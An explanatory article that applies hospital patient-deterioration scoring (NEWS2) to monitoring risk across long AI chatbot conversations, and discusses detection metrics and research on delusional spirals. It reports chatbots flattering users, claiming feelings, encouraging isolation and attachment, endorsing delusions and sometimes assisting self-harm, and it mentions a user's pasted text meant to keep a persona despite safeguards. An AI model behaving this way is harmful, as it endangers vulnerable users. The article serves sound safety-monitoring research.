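# Monitoring risk in long AI conversations with methods from patient deterioration scoring

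## What patient deterioration scores are and why conversations raise a similar problem

A patient deterioration score is a number that hospital staff calculate from routine bedside observations, such as pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure, to notice in time when a patient is getting worse. It is usually called an early warning score, or warning score for short. The score rises as the observations depart from normal, and above a set value the ward has to call for more skilled help. Hospitals in the United Kingdom have to use a warning score, and the standard one in the English health service is NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score. Staff score most inpatients every few hours, and Gerry, Bonnici and colleagues (2020), in *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients*, estimate that the scores are used hundreds of millions of times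 a year.

Companies that run AI chat systems seem to have a related problem. A system may exchange hundreds of messages with one person, and risk can build up across messages that each look acceptable. Yet most automatic safety checks rate a single turn at a time (one user message and the system's reply), as *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) points out. This is much like a nurse monitoring a patient by the current pulse alone, with no chart of earlier readings.

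### The finding behind the scores

In a 1990 study by Schein and colleagues of 64 hospital patients who had gone into cardiac arrest, 84% had measurable signs of deterioration in the eight hours before. Fieselmann, Hendryx and colleagues (1993), in *Respiratory Rate Predicts Cardiopulmonary Arrest for Internal Medicine Inpatients*, add that 34 of the 64 had respiratory complaints, and that most had no underlying disease likely to kill them quickly. So there were some hours in which to intervene, and many of these patients had something to gain from it.

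The 84% is the share of arrests that had a warning beforehand, because Schein and colleagues started from arrests and looked back. Finding out how many patients show the same signs and then recover takes a comparison group. Fieselmann and colleagues compared 59 patients who arrested on the internal medicine units of an American teaching hospital with 91 from the same units who did not. Over 72 hours, 54% of the arrest patients had at least one breathing rate above 27 a minute, against 17% of the others. For 20 of the 32 arrest patients with such a reading, the first one came on the first of the three days, well before the arrest. Pulse and blood pressure were of little use as predictors.

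Later and larger data suggest that warning signs before cardiac arrest are common but far from universal. Among 7,851 arrest patients in *The prevalence and significance of abnormal vital signs*, 59.4% had an abnormal vital sign one to four hours before the arrest, and only 13.4% had a severely abnormal one. Changes in the readings over time are also informative. In *Prediction of In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest in the Intensive Care Unit*, patients who went on to arrest worsened progressively over the last several hours while the comparison patients stayed stable, although the researchers could not tell from the plot exactly when the decline began.

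Morgan, Williams and Wright, of James Paget University Hospital in Norfolk, England, presented the first warning score in 1997. It was an aggregate score, in which each vital sign was given points for how far it was from normal and the nurse added them up. Holland and Kellett (2023), in *The United Kingdom’s National Early Warning Score*, stress that Morgan's team wanted to get skilled help to the bedside in time and never meant to predict who would die. Holland and Kellett compare a warning score to a fire alarm, which should be judged by the fires it helps people put out rather than by whether it predicts which buildings will burn down.

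### Detection and response

A deterioration score helps a patient only if someone responds to it, so hospitals pair scoring with an emergency team. Together they form a rapid response system, which clinicians divide into two limbs, either of which can fail while the other works. The afferent limb is detection, which involves taking the readings, recognising that they are bad and calling the team. The efferent limb is the response, meaning the team that arrives and what it does.

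Barbosa, Gomes and colleagues (2016) reviewed 285 emergency team calls at Hospital Pedro Hispano in Portugal for *Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team*. In 63 of them (22.1%), staff called more than fifteen minutes after the patient met the criteria. More of these patients died before discharge (54.0% against 50.5%), but a difference that small could easily be chance in a sample of this size. The 22.1% also excludes every patient for whom staff never called the team. *Diurnal variation in the performance of rapid response systems* divides such failures into three stages: staff may miss the abnormal reading, fail to record it, or record it and not act. Some patients reach intensive care without ever triggering an alert for staff to act on, according to *Successfully initiating an escalation of care in acute ward settings*.

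Patients can also remain at risk after staff have detected the deterioration and the rapid response team has come. In Copenhagen, Sørensen and Petersen (2015), in *Performance of the efferent limb of a rapid response system*, followed up 253 calls to the team. Twenty-four hours after 58 of them (23%), the patient was still on the ward with a score high enough to justify calling the team again. Sørensen and Petersen can only guess at the reasons; one guess is that ward staff felt they could not call a second time. The score itself is also part of the problem. Holland and Kellett note that a doctor cannot learn what is wrong from a high total, and so has to go back to the individual measurements at the bedside.

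### A conversation in which every turn passes

In an invented example, a woman writes to a chat system late at night about sleeping badly, and it suggests a bedtime routine. A week later, in the same conversation, she mentions that she skipped dinner with friends to talk to it, and it answers that it is always glad of her company. She then writes that her sister thinks she relies on it too much, and it replies that her sister may not understand how much these talks help. Finally, she writes that she has stopped taking her sister's calls, and it tells her that protecting her own peace is reasonable. A checker rates the risk of each turn from 0 to 1 and intervenes at 0.5. It gives these four turns 0.05, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35, so it never intervenes, though a friend who read the whole conversation would probably be worried.

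Mishra and colleagues define this kind of failure formally, under the name conversational risk accumulation. Let *g* be a function that rates each turn by itself, and *τ* the threshold for a single turn. A conversation shows accumulated risk if three conditions hold:

- the conversation as a whole violates a policy;
- the highest value of *g* over all its turns stays below *τ*;
- some other function *G*, which rates each turn in the light of everything before it, reaches a threshold *θ* set for the conversation.

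In the invented case, *τ* is 0.5 and the highest *g* is 0.35. A function that gives every conversation the top rating would satisfy the third condition, so *G* is useful only if it also stays below *θ* on harmless conversations. Whether it does has to be measured. Mishra and colleagues therefore test their detector on both harmful conversations and harmless ones of the same length on matching topics.

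The closest parallel to Schein's finding for conversations is in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), where ratings of concerning chatbot behaviour rose with the number of turns across 810 simulated conversations. The conversations fell into four groups: one stayed at low risk, one escalated gradually, one showed concerning behaviour just after the first turn that then persisted, and one rose in risk and then declined. Only the gradual group resembles the woman's case. The parallel with Schein is also loose. A cardiac arrest is a separate event from the breathing rate that precedes it, so one can test whether breathing rate predicts the arrest. In the simulations, the risk rating itself rose, and because there were no real users, there was no later harm for it to predict.

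The comparison with hospitals is therefore a hypothesis, and each part of it has to be tested separately. Even if adding up several signals works both on wards and on transcripts, we still wouldn't know whether anyone can set a sensible threshold for a conversation, or whether the person who receives the alert can do anything useful with it. Warning scores are also not a proven success in hospitals. *A retrospective records review comparing the care of patients* finds little evidence, despite many studies, that they strongly improve safety.

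### What the monitor is watching

On a ward, a deterioration score measures only the patient's physical condition, not the doctors' performance. But a conversation monitor has at least three things to track.

A monitor can track the user's state. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a system that looks for signs that a user may harm themselves or someone else. This is the closest match to a warning score, but the monitor can use only the user's words.

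A second option is the AI system's behaviour, which Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) argue for in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*. Their detectors check each reply for eight behaviours, including claiming to be conscious, encouraging attachment and presenting the system as a substitute for human relationships. They reason that psychological harm depends on the user's circumstances, which the monitor cannot see, whereas it can see the reply, which is also the part of the exchange that the developer can change. However, a detection is not evidence of harm, since a single affectionate sentence may harm nobody. They also leave what to do about a detection to future work, so they have built only the detection part, or afferent limb.

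The third is the interaction, or how the two sides influence each other over time. Mishra and colleagues measure three things that can't be measured from a single message: how far the conversation has drifted from its original purpose, how much sensitive information has accumulated, and whether the system refuses less often than it did earlier.

Whether a monitor tracks the user's state or the system's behaviour determines what counts as an error. If the woman's sister is violent, cutting contact is good for her, and an alert that she is in danger of isolating herself is a false alarm. An alert that the system belittled a human relationship is still correct, because the reply did that whatever the sister is like. If a suicidal user receives faultless replies, a monitor of the user's state should raise an alert, but a monitor of the system's behaviour should not. Two teams that choose differently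 could therefore honestly report quite different accuracy for the same detector on the same transcripts.

Even when it is settled what an alert should detect, its measured accuracy can depend on how the labels are decided. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, 84% of the alerts for harm to others were correct under a conservative labelling rule, but only 55% were correct under a majority vote of the annotators. The figures for self-harm hardly changed. Where at least two annotators agreed that a conversation contained a risk, they picked the same turn as its onset in only 61.3% of cases. This is similar to the problem with arrest patients whose decline had no visible starting point.

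### How to measure whether a monitor is right

Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 conversations, of which 20 are true cases by whatever definition its makers chose. The numbers are invented.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True case | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that trigger an alert, here 16 of 20, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of harmless cases that don't trigger one, here 882 of 980, or 90%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that are true cases, here 16 of 114, or about 14%. Machine-learning papers usually call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision". Accuracy, the share of all conversations classified correctly, is not very useful when true cases are rare. This monitor classifies 898 of the 1,000 conversations correctly, but a monitor that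 never raised an alert would classify 980 correctly.

Positive predictive value depends on how common true cases are. If 200 of the 1,000 conversations were true cases, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 160 correct alerts and 80 false ones, and the value would rise to 67%. Fieselmann and colleagues chose not to compute it because only 4.3 in every 1,000 admissions to their units ended in an arrest. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that, per 1,000 admissions, a breathing rate above 27 would flag about two of the four patients who go on to arrest and about 170 who do not.

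These figures are all calculated at a single threshold. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC does not depend on how rare true cases are, so it can make a monitor look better than it is. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (Sadanandan, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.79 for a model that predicts deterioration in intensive care. The model's area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the positive predictive value averaged over all levels of sensitivity, was only 0.19, compared with 0.028 for random guessing.

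*Calibration* is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. If the monitor in the table gave each of its 114 alerts a risk of 50%, about 57 should be true cases. Only 16 were, so its calibration would be poor. A monitor can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated, because halving every probability it gives would leave the AUROC unchanged. Researchers often don't check calibration. Gerry and colleagues found that only 13 of 84 studies that tested a warning score on new patients did so.

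All of this also depends on what counts as a case. Sadanandan's model makes a prediction every hour, and 2.8% of those hourly predictions were true cases, although 48% of the intensive care stays included a deterioration event. In conversations, a case could similarly be a turn, a whole conversation or a person. A monitor with a specificity of 99% per turn has about a 40% chance of raising at least one false alert over a harmless conversation of 50 turns, if its errors are independent. Akpinar and colleagues found detections bunching in adjacent turns, so the errors are probably not quite independent. In that case the chance would be lower, but still far above the 1% one might expect from 99% specificity.

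## How a hospital warning score is calculated

To calculate NEWS2, a nurse takes six observations: breathing rate, oxygen saturation (the percentage of haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen), systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two figures), pulse, level of consciousness and temperature. Each gets 0 to 3 points, and a patient on extra oxygen gets 2 more, so the total can range from 0 to 20. The bands below come from the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), which introduced the current version. Where two bands get the same points, the lower one comes first.

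| Observation | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate (per minute) | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or below; 25 or above |
| Oxygen saturation, scale 1 (%) | 96 or above | 94–95 | 92–93 | 91 or below |
| Oxygen saturation, scale 2 (%) | 88–92; 93 or above if on air | 86–87; 93–94 if on oxygen | 84–85; 95–96 if on oxygen | 83 or below; 97 or above if on oxygen |
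| Air or oxygen | Air | | Oxygen | |
| Systolic pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or below; 220 or above |
| Pulse (per minute) | 51–90 | 41–50; 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or below; 131 or above |
| Consciousness | Alert | | | Newly confused, or not fully awake |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0; 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or above | 35.0 or below |

For example, an alert patient on room air might have a breathing rate of 22, a saturation of 94%, a systolic pressure of 105, a pulse of 95 and a temperature of 38.3. The breathing rate falls in the 21–24 band and gets 2 points. Saturation, blood pressure, pulse and temperature get 1 each, and being alert and on room air adds nothing. The total is 6, which is enough to require an urgent review.

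A small difference in one reading can make the total jump. Fast breathing has no 1-point band, so a rate of 20 scores 0 and a rate of 21 scores 2. If the nurse had counted 20 breaths instead of 22, this patient would have scored 4 and needed no urgent review. *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units* (Woolfe Loftus, Smith and Aitken, 2025) lists inaccurate breathing rates among the ways ward staff depart from the protocol. A single reading can also add no more than 3 points. A saturation of 91% already scores 3, so a further fall to 80% doesn't change the total.

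### The second oxygen scale

Staff use scale 1 for most patients. Scale 2 is for people with hypercapnic respiratory failure, in which carbon dioxide builds up in the blood, usually because of chronic lung disease. Too much oxygen can make the build-up dangerous, so doctors aim for a saturation of only 88–92%.

The original 2012 score had no second scale. A patient on oxygen with a saturation of 90%, the level their doctors wanted, got 3 points for the saturation and 2 for the oxygen, which was enough for an urgent alert. Staff could lower the score by giving more oxygen, but that was harmful. On scale 2, the same patient gets a total of 2 points, and raising the saturation to 97% on oxygen would add 3.

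The change has had mixed results. Plummer, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Predictive Accuracy of the National Early Warning Score 2*, cite a comparison in which NEWS2 had higher specificity than the original score for patients with a documented diagnosis of this kind of failure, but lower sensitivity and specificity for patients only at risk of it.

### What adding the points assumes

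Adding points makes sense only if the normal ranges are known. The Royal College's working group could draw on the ranges in earlier scores. It ruled out NEWS2 for children under 16 and pregnant women because their bodies respond differently to illness. Children in England have a separate score, which the health service is extending to emergency departments this winter (Kirby, 2026, *EDs to get new warning system to identify deteriorating health in children*).

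The points also have to be roughly interchangeable, because a point for fever adds as much to the total as a point for a fast pulse. The working group set them using its members' clinical opinion, the weights in existing scores, and an analysis of almost 200,000 sets of observations from one British hospital. The weights therefore partly reflect judgement, such as the view that high blood pressure matters much less than low blood pressure in acute illness, which is why every systolic reading from 111 to 219 scores 0.

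Finally, each sign should add information that the others do not already give. Adding the points is exactly right if they are proportional to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio (how much more common a reading is among patients who deteriorate than among those who don't) and if the signs vary independently within each of those two groups. On a ward, the signs often change together. For example, a patient with a fever of 39.5°C, a pulse of 115 and a breathing rate of 22 gets 2 points for each, though all three may have the same cause. The Royal College of Physicians sees this as a reason to add the signs, since several disturbed signs are better evidence of illness than one. That seems right, but the total may still exaggerate how much the extra signs add.

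Anyone who adds up signals from a conversation makes the same assumptions, but has no records comparable to hospital bedside charts for working out what is normal.

### Two patients who both score 6

Suppose a second patient has a breathing rate of 16, a saturation of 97% on room air, a pulse of 84 and a temperature of 36.8, which all score 0. But the systolic pressure is 88 and the patient is newly confused, which score 3 points each. The total is also 6, so it doesn't distinguish this patient from the first. The first patient has five mildly abnormal signs, a pattern that would fit an infection. The second has two severely abnormal signs and might be bleeding, reacting to a drug, or in the late stages of an infection.

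If both patients had an infection, a cruder score called qSOFA would separate them. It gives one point each for a breathing rate of 22 or more, a systolic pressure of 100 or less, and an altered mental state, and a total of 2 or more indicates high risk. The first patient scores 1 and the second scores 2. The Royal College cites a study of emergency patients with suspected infection in which 3% of those who scored 0 or 1 died, compared with 24% of those who scored 2 or more. The patients in that study had varying NEWS2 totals, so the gap would probably be smaller among patients who all scored 6 on NEWS2.

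### Personal baselines and missing history

*Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2* (Riccalton, Threlfall and colleagues, 2025) reviews twelve studies of altered versions of the score and collects the main criticisms of it. The first is that normal readings differ between people. A fit person with a resting pulse of 48 and a systolic pressure of 98 scores 3 when well. Someone whose systolic pressure is usually 165 could drop to 115 and score no points.

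NEWS2 allows for a patient's own baseline only in its second oxygen scale and its scoring of confusion. Confusion adds points only if it is new, but staff who can't tell must assume that it is. If a patient's blood pressure may be naturally low, the Royal College suggests checking earlier records, but the points stay the same whatever the records show. A related objection is that an abnormal reading can be a healthy response. Some fevers may help the body fight an infection, and staff could end up treating them because the score is rising.

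The other main criticism is that the score doesn't reflect whether the patient is getting better or worse. A patient who has come down from 9 to 6 gets the same score as one who has gone up from 1 to 6. The nurse can see the difference on the chart, and the Royal College tells staff to follow the trend.

The score can miss a growing need for oxygen, for example. A patient on any amount of extra oxygen gets 2 points, so the score doesn't change if staff have to keep turning the oxygen up to hold the saturation steady. Riccalton and colleagues cite a hospital study in which a significant proportion of cardiac arrests followed abnormalities that NEWS2 had missed, and half of those abnormalities involved a new or growing need for oxygen.

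The proposed modifications mostly follow from these criticisms:

- **Grading the oxygen.** Three studies replaced the flat 2 points with more categories or weights, and all three predicted deterioration better.
- **Adding history.** Three studies did this, and again all three reported an improvement. The simplest added the patient's highest score in the previous 24 hours, and the most elaborate used 38 features of how the readings had changed.
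- **Adding age.** Results were mixed. In one study age improved the prediction of death in hospital but not of admission to intensive care.

Eleven of the twelve studies found an improvement for at least one outcome, but this evidence is weaker than it sounds. Ten used old records, and Riccalton and colleagues warn that researchers working this way can try many variables and report the ones that help. Only half the studies used outcomes of the kind NEWS2 was designed to predict, and none tested whether patients fared better. The case for grading oxygen looks strongest, because the flat 2 points for supplemental oxygen clearly ignore how much a patient receives.

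### Why the score has stayed simple

The Royal College's working group knowingly left out some information. It gave no points for age because it thought the relationship between age and acute illness was too complex to justify an arbitrary number. It left out urine output because staff don't measure it for most patients. The group's main worry was that nobody would use a complicated score. It wanted one that any nurse or ambulance crew could work out from measurements they already took, and that meant the same thing in every hospital. Before 2012, British hospitals used many different scores, so the same patient could get a different number at another hospital.

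Standardisation also makes the score hard to change. Primary Care Notebook's *National Early Warning Score (NEWS)* notes that national sepsis guidance now grades risk by NEWS2 thresholds. A hospital that altered the weights would therefore also change which patients count as at high risk of sepsis.

Many hospitals now record observations electronically and let software add up the score, so ease of arithmetic is a weaker reason to keep the scoring simple. A simple total is still useful because a nurse can see within seconds which signs produced it. More inputs do not always improve a score. One study in Riccalton and colleagues' review tested a shorter score that left out blood pressure, consciousness, temperature and oxygen data and added age. It predicted transfer to intensive care better than NEWS2 did, but was worse at predicting death.

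### Single triggers and worried staff

Some hospitals use single triggers instead of a total score. Under the medical emergency team system, which began at Liverpool Hospital in Sydney in 1990, staff call the team as soon as any one sign passes an extreme limit. This is quick and needs no arithmetic, but it can miss a patient with several moderately bad signs. The Royal College notes that a patient can reach 12 on NEWS2 without scoring 3 for any sign, with 2 points each for breathing, saturation, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and being on oxygen. It also cites a comparison of the original NEWS with 44 sets of single-trigger criteria, covering almost 104,000 admissions, in which the single triggers produced high rates of alerts. The college published NEWS, so it isn't a neutral source, but its argument about moderate signs still holds.

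NEWS2 also requires a ward doctor to review any patient who scores 3 for a single sign, even if the total is low. In 2012 the Royal College of Physicians ranked a 3 for one sign as equal to a total of 5. It downgraded the rule after an analysis found that escalating every such case would add 40% to the workload and detect only 3% more bad outcomes.

The Sydney criteria also let staff call the team for any patient who seriously worried them, whatever the readings. Similarly, NEWS2 says a concerned nurse should escalate regardless of the score, but a nurse who thinks the score is too high must ask someone more senior.

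Some evidence suggests that nurses' worry helps predict deterioration. A systematic review, *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, identified 37 signs and symptoms behind this worry, sorted them into ten groups, and found that nurses often described being worried before the vital signs changed. All of that evidence was retrospective, though, and nurses can easily remember having been worried about a patient who later collapsed. *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019) avoided this problem by having nurses rate their worry on a five-point scale at the start of each shift. Over 31,159 patient-shifts with 169 outcome events, worry predicted deterioration within 24 hours. The study also tracked transfers to intensive care, which a worried nurse can help bring about, so some of the link may reflect the nurse's own actions.

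Martha's Rule lets anyone who is alarmed about a patient, including family, start an urgent review. The United Kingdom introduced it after a 13-year-old girl died of sepsis and staff had not acted on her family's concerns. *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients may not identify the need* cites the rule as one way to include observations that a score leaves out.

A score might also make staff less observant. Woolfe Loftus and colleagues suggest that nurses who rely on one may attend only to vital signs. They asked 34 nurses in coronary care units how they would assess a patient who was breathing fast but had a NEWS2 of only 3. The median nurse scored 5 on a 24-item checklist. The study had no comparison group without a score, so the narrow assessments may have had some other cause.

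The Individual Early Warning Score combines numbers and judgement by letting nurses raise or lower the total after examining the patient. In a trial at several hospitals, it was non-inferior to the ordinary score on deaths within 30 days, meaning that any increase in deaths was within a margin the researchers had set in advance.

### Scores that a computer learns from records

Researchers can also let a computer set the weights. Plummer and colleagues are training a possible successor to NEWS2 on patient records from Newcastle upon Tyne between December 2018 and June 2024. The inputs include age, sex, ethnicity, body mass index, urine output, pain, the percentage of oxygen in the air the patient breathes, and blood pressure lying and standing. They also include nursing concern, so staff worry could become part of the score.

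The team may use gradient boosting, in which the computer builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Such a model doesn't have to score each sign separately, as adding points does. A pulse of 95 could count for more in a patient with low blood pressure than in one with a fever, and two signs that usually rise together need not count twice. However, nobody could work out the score by hand or easily see why it had gone up. The model would also reflect the patients and habits of one group of hospitals, so the team plans to test it elsewhere. The team expected first results by the end of 2026 and hopes to have the system in use across the United Kingdom by 2029.

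## What can be measured in a conversation and how it changes over turns

Nurses were taking pulses and temperatures long before Morgan's team combined them into a score. Conversations have no standard set of observations, so anyone designing a score for them must first decide what to observe. The available data are mostly the text and time of each message.

The longest list of candidate signals, with 28 kinds of message, comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). The team, which included a psychiatrist, collected the logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The logs hold 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and all 19 people show delusional thinking in them. The team chose the 28 kinds after reading samples of the logs. A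 language model then rated from 0 to 10 how well every message matched each kind, using the three preceding messages as context. A rating of at least 7 counted as a detection for most kinds, and at least 9 for messages about harm.

Like Schein and colleagues with their arrest patients, Moore and colleagues selected people who had already been harmed and examined what came before. They had no comparison group, and they warn that their inventory describes these 19 people and cannot be used to distinguish a delusional conversation from an ordinary one.

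### Signals from the user

About 15.5% of user messages in the logs showed delusional thinking, such as the belief that the user had made the chatbot conscious or had discovered a way to travel faster than light. The inventory also covers loneliness, psychiatric diagnoses that users mention, affection for the chatbot, and thoughts of suicide or violence. It has no separate category for hopelessness, although that is an obvious candidate. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, psychiatrists made hopelessness a core trait of their simulated depressed users.

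The most serious signals were rare, even among people who had been harmed. Two researchers checked the model's detections by hand and confirmed only 69 messages that expressed suicidal thoughts and 82 that expressed violent ones. These messages would barely change a score that added up how often each signal occurred, so they probably need a separate rule, like the one NEWS2 has for any single sign that scores 3.

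A monitor can detect a user's state only if the user types something revealing, whereas a nurse can take the pulse of a patient who says nothing. Someone who hides suicidal thoughts from the chatbot will therefore appear well. What users type can also mislead, because people write fiction and role-play with chatbots. But ignoring these passages isn't safe. One of the 19 began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that the chatbot was a conscious version of a fictional character.

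Chatbots can also reply very differently to the same user message. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. A monitor that read only the user's messages would miss this difference.

### Signals from the AI system

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages in the logs contained sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise. In 37.5% of messages, the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had great significance, and in 21.2% it claimed or implied that it was conscious or had feelings.

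Akpinar and colleagues chose a narrower set of signals. They wanted behaviours that could plausibly lead to harm, were tightly defined, and could be recognised from a single reply. In four of the eight, the system claims to be conscious, to have emotions, to have a physical body, or to have a human past. The other four concern its relationship with the user. The system may say that it needs the user to stay, present itself as better than human company, promise to agree whatever happens, or help the user spy on or expose another person. A reply that only explains theories of machine consciousness doesn't count. Ordinary praise doesn't count either, so these detectors would miss much of the flattery in the 19 logs.

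Detection works in two stages. Software first converts a reply into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning, and a separate statistical model for each behaviour uses them to estimate how likely that behaviour is. Akpinar and colleagues deliberately made this stage oversensitive, setting thresholds that let through at least 90% of the true cases in their development data. A large language model then judges each reply that passes three times, and the majority verdict stands. A detection counts only if both stages agree. The first stage saves money by reducing calls to the more expensive language model. It cut them by about 97% on WildChat, a large collection of everyday conversations with older OpenAI models.

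A monitor could also look for drift from the system's usual character. It could estimate this by giving the same model the latest user message with and without the earlier conversation and comparing the replies. Some users try to cause this drift. One of the 19 asked for a ritual text that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite its safeguards, then pasted it into several conversations. A monitor that started afresh with each conversation would lose this history.

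### Signals from the exchange

Messages from one side alone don't show which side is influencing the other. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this influence in the logs of the same 19 users. They labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion and fitted a model in which every such message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades each turn. The strengths below are in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that a message endorses a delusion. The half-life is the number of turns it takes for an influence to fall by half.

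| Influence | Strength | Half-life in turns |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 |

A delusional message from the user has a strong effect on the chatbot, but the effect is almost gone after a few turns. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages starts weaker but lasts much longer, with about a quarter remaining after five turns. Because the chatbots endorsed delusions often (28.6% of their messages, against 15.3% of the users'), these small effects added up. Averaged over the logs, the chatbot's influence on itself was the largest of the four influences and roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion.

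If that is right, a monitor should give some weight to what the system said several turns ago, even if the user has since calmed down. The model also fitted the logs clearly worse when Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot's influence on the user, which counts against the idea that the chatbots only echoed their users. But the method shows only that some messages help predict others. A long stretch on one topic could make each side look as if it were influencing its own later messages. An experiment would settle the matter, but Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical to run one on real people.

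### How the readings change over turns

Researchers can experiment on simulated users and run the same user many times. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* created 30 simulated users by combining each of five psychiatric vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, with each of six things a user might want, such as permission to do something risky. A language model played each user in three conversations of at most ten turns with each of nine chatbots. The same language model, in a separate role, rated every turn from 1 to 10 on 13 aspects of risk.

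Concerning behaviour rose fastest over the turns for simulated users with mania or psychosis. Some of the rise probably comes from the method, because the model playing the user had instructions to look for ways to make the chatbot fail, and later turns came after more pushing. But users without any vulnerability, who wanted the same six kinds of thing, drew less concerning replies.

The four trajectories described earlier (low risk, gradual escalation, early escalation and recovery) overlap. They scored only 0.32 on a measure where 0 means that groups run together and 1 means that they are cleanly separate. Early escalation is still a problem for any monitor that waits for a steady rise, because the risk jumps after the first turn and then stays high.

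The model that rated each turn saw only one user message and the reply to it, because the researchers wanted a higher rating to mean that the latest reply was worse, regardless of the rest of the conversation. As a result, a reply that is harmful only because of something said earlier gets a low rating. When the woman in the invented example stops taking her sister's calls, a rater that hasn't seen the earlier turns could easily find the reply about protecting her peace harmless. This seems to have mattered little in the simulations, since the average of a conversation's turn ratings correlated at 0.87 with a rating of the whole conversation. But those conversations were short, and the simulated users were trying to provoke failures that a rater could recognise.

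The 13 ratings also overlapped heavily. About 62% of the variation between conversations lay along a single dimension, which ran from good therapeutic quality to flattery, reinforced beliefs and help with risky acts. Adding up all 13 ratings would therefore count much of the same thing several times, as happens when scoring a patient whose fever, fast pulse and fast breathing share one cause. A total would also hide the difference captured by the next dimension, which accounted for 8.5% of the variation and separated dependence and avoidance from stigma and open harm to others.

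### Does one bad reply lead to another?

Akpinar and colleagues looked at whether their eight behaviours persist from one reply to the next. They used excerpts from the logs of 18 harmed users, which Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) had prepared to test a range of models in *DelusionEval*. After a reply that encouraged attachment, the next reply was 7.3 times as likely as average to do the same. For claims of emotion, the least persistent behaviour they could measure, the figure was 3.6. Different behaviours also tended to appear in the same reply, 3.6 to 15.3 times as often as they would by chance.

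These figures are hard to interpret because they mix differences between conversations with changes within them. Suppose 20% of replies encourage attachment in one conversation out of ten, and none do in the other nine. The average rate is then 2%. After a monitor detects one such reply, the chance that the next reply also encourages attachment is 20%, ten times the average, even if no reply affects the next. So persistence helps a monitor find bad conversations, but it doesn't show that they are getting worse.

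The simulations offer better evidence that one reply affects the next. In 518 conversations, the researchers found the first reply that scored 7 or more for concern, replaced it with a calmer one, and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning than in an unaltered copy of the same conversation. Over five turns, the difference averaged 0.41 points on the ten-point scale and did not clearly fade. This suggests that a concerning reply makes later ones worse, though the effect is small and a language model played the user.

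How quickly a chatbot gives in depends on how the user applies pressure. Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, had a language model play 50 virtual patients in conversations of up to 20 turns with DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. The patient either followed a script that slowly raised the pressure or adapted to each reply and pressed on any sign of weakness. They looked for six kinds of failure, including taking on the role of a therapist and endorsing self-harm, and ended each conversation at the first one.

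The two versions produced failures almost equally often, in 87.3% and 88% of conversations, but the first failure came at turn 9.21 on average with the script and at turn 4.64 with the adaptive patient. The script's slow build-up must explain some of that gap. About half of all failures were promises of certainty, such as telling a frightened person that they will definitely be fine. Such a sentence looks kind on its own, and a monitor built to find dangerous content would probably miss it. Every conversation stopped at the first failure, so the study could not measure how many would have recovered.

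All of these simulated conversations are far shorter than the real ones, in which some people exchanged tens of thousands of messages over a few months. *DelusionEval* comes closer to that scale. It gives various models the real history up to a user's message and rates each model's reply. With 350 earlier messages from the same conversation added to that history, the rate at which a model failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

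Longer histories can contain more bad replies for the model to copy, so the analysis adjusted for how often the behaviour had already appeared. After this adjustment, every 100 extra messages still raised delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and replies that played up the relationship by about 6, and lowered discouragement of harm by about 4. Flattery showed no clear change. This is the best evidence so far that long conversations themselves weaken a system's safeguards, because only the history before the user's latest message varied.

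Newer models did not reliably do better on these histories. GPT-5.4 gave delusional replies 15.6% of the time, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o. But GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than both, gave them only 32.3% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is newer than GPT-4o, gave them 64.1% of the time. Every model had a lower rate than the original replies in the transcripts, which were delusional 86.2% of the time, but this comparison is biased in the models' favor because the designers had picked those passages for their harmful replies. The test also can't show where another model would have taken the conversation, because each new reply is discarded after it is rated and the user's next message still responds to the original chatbot.

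### The Allan Brooks case

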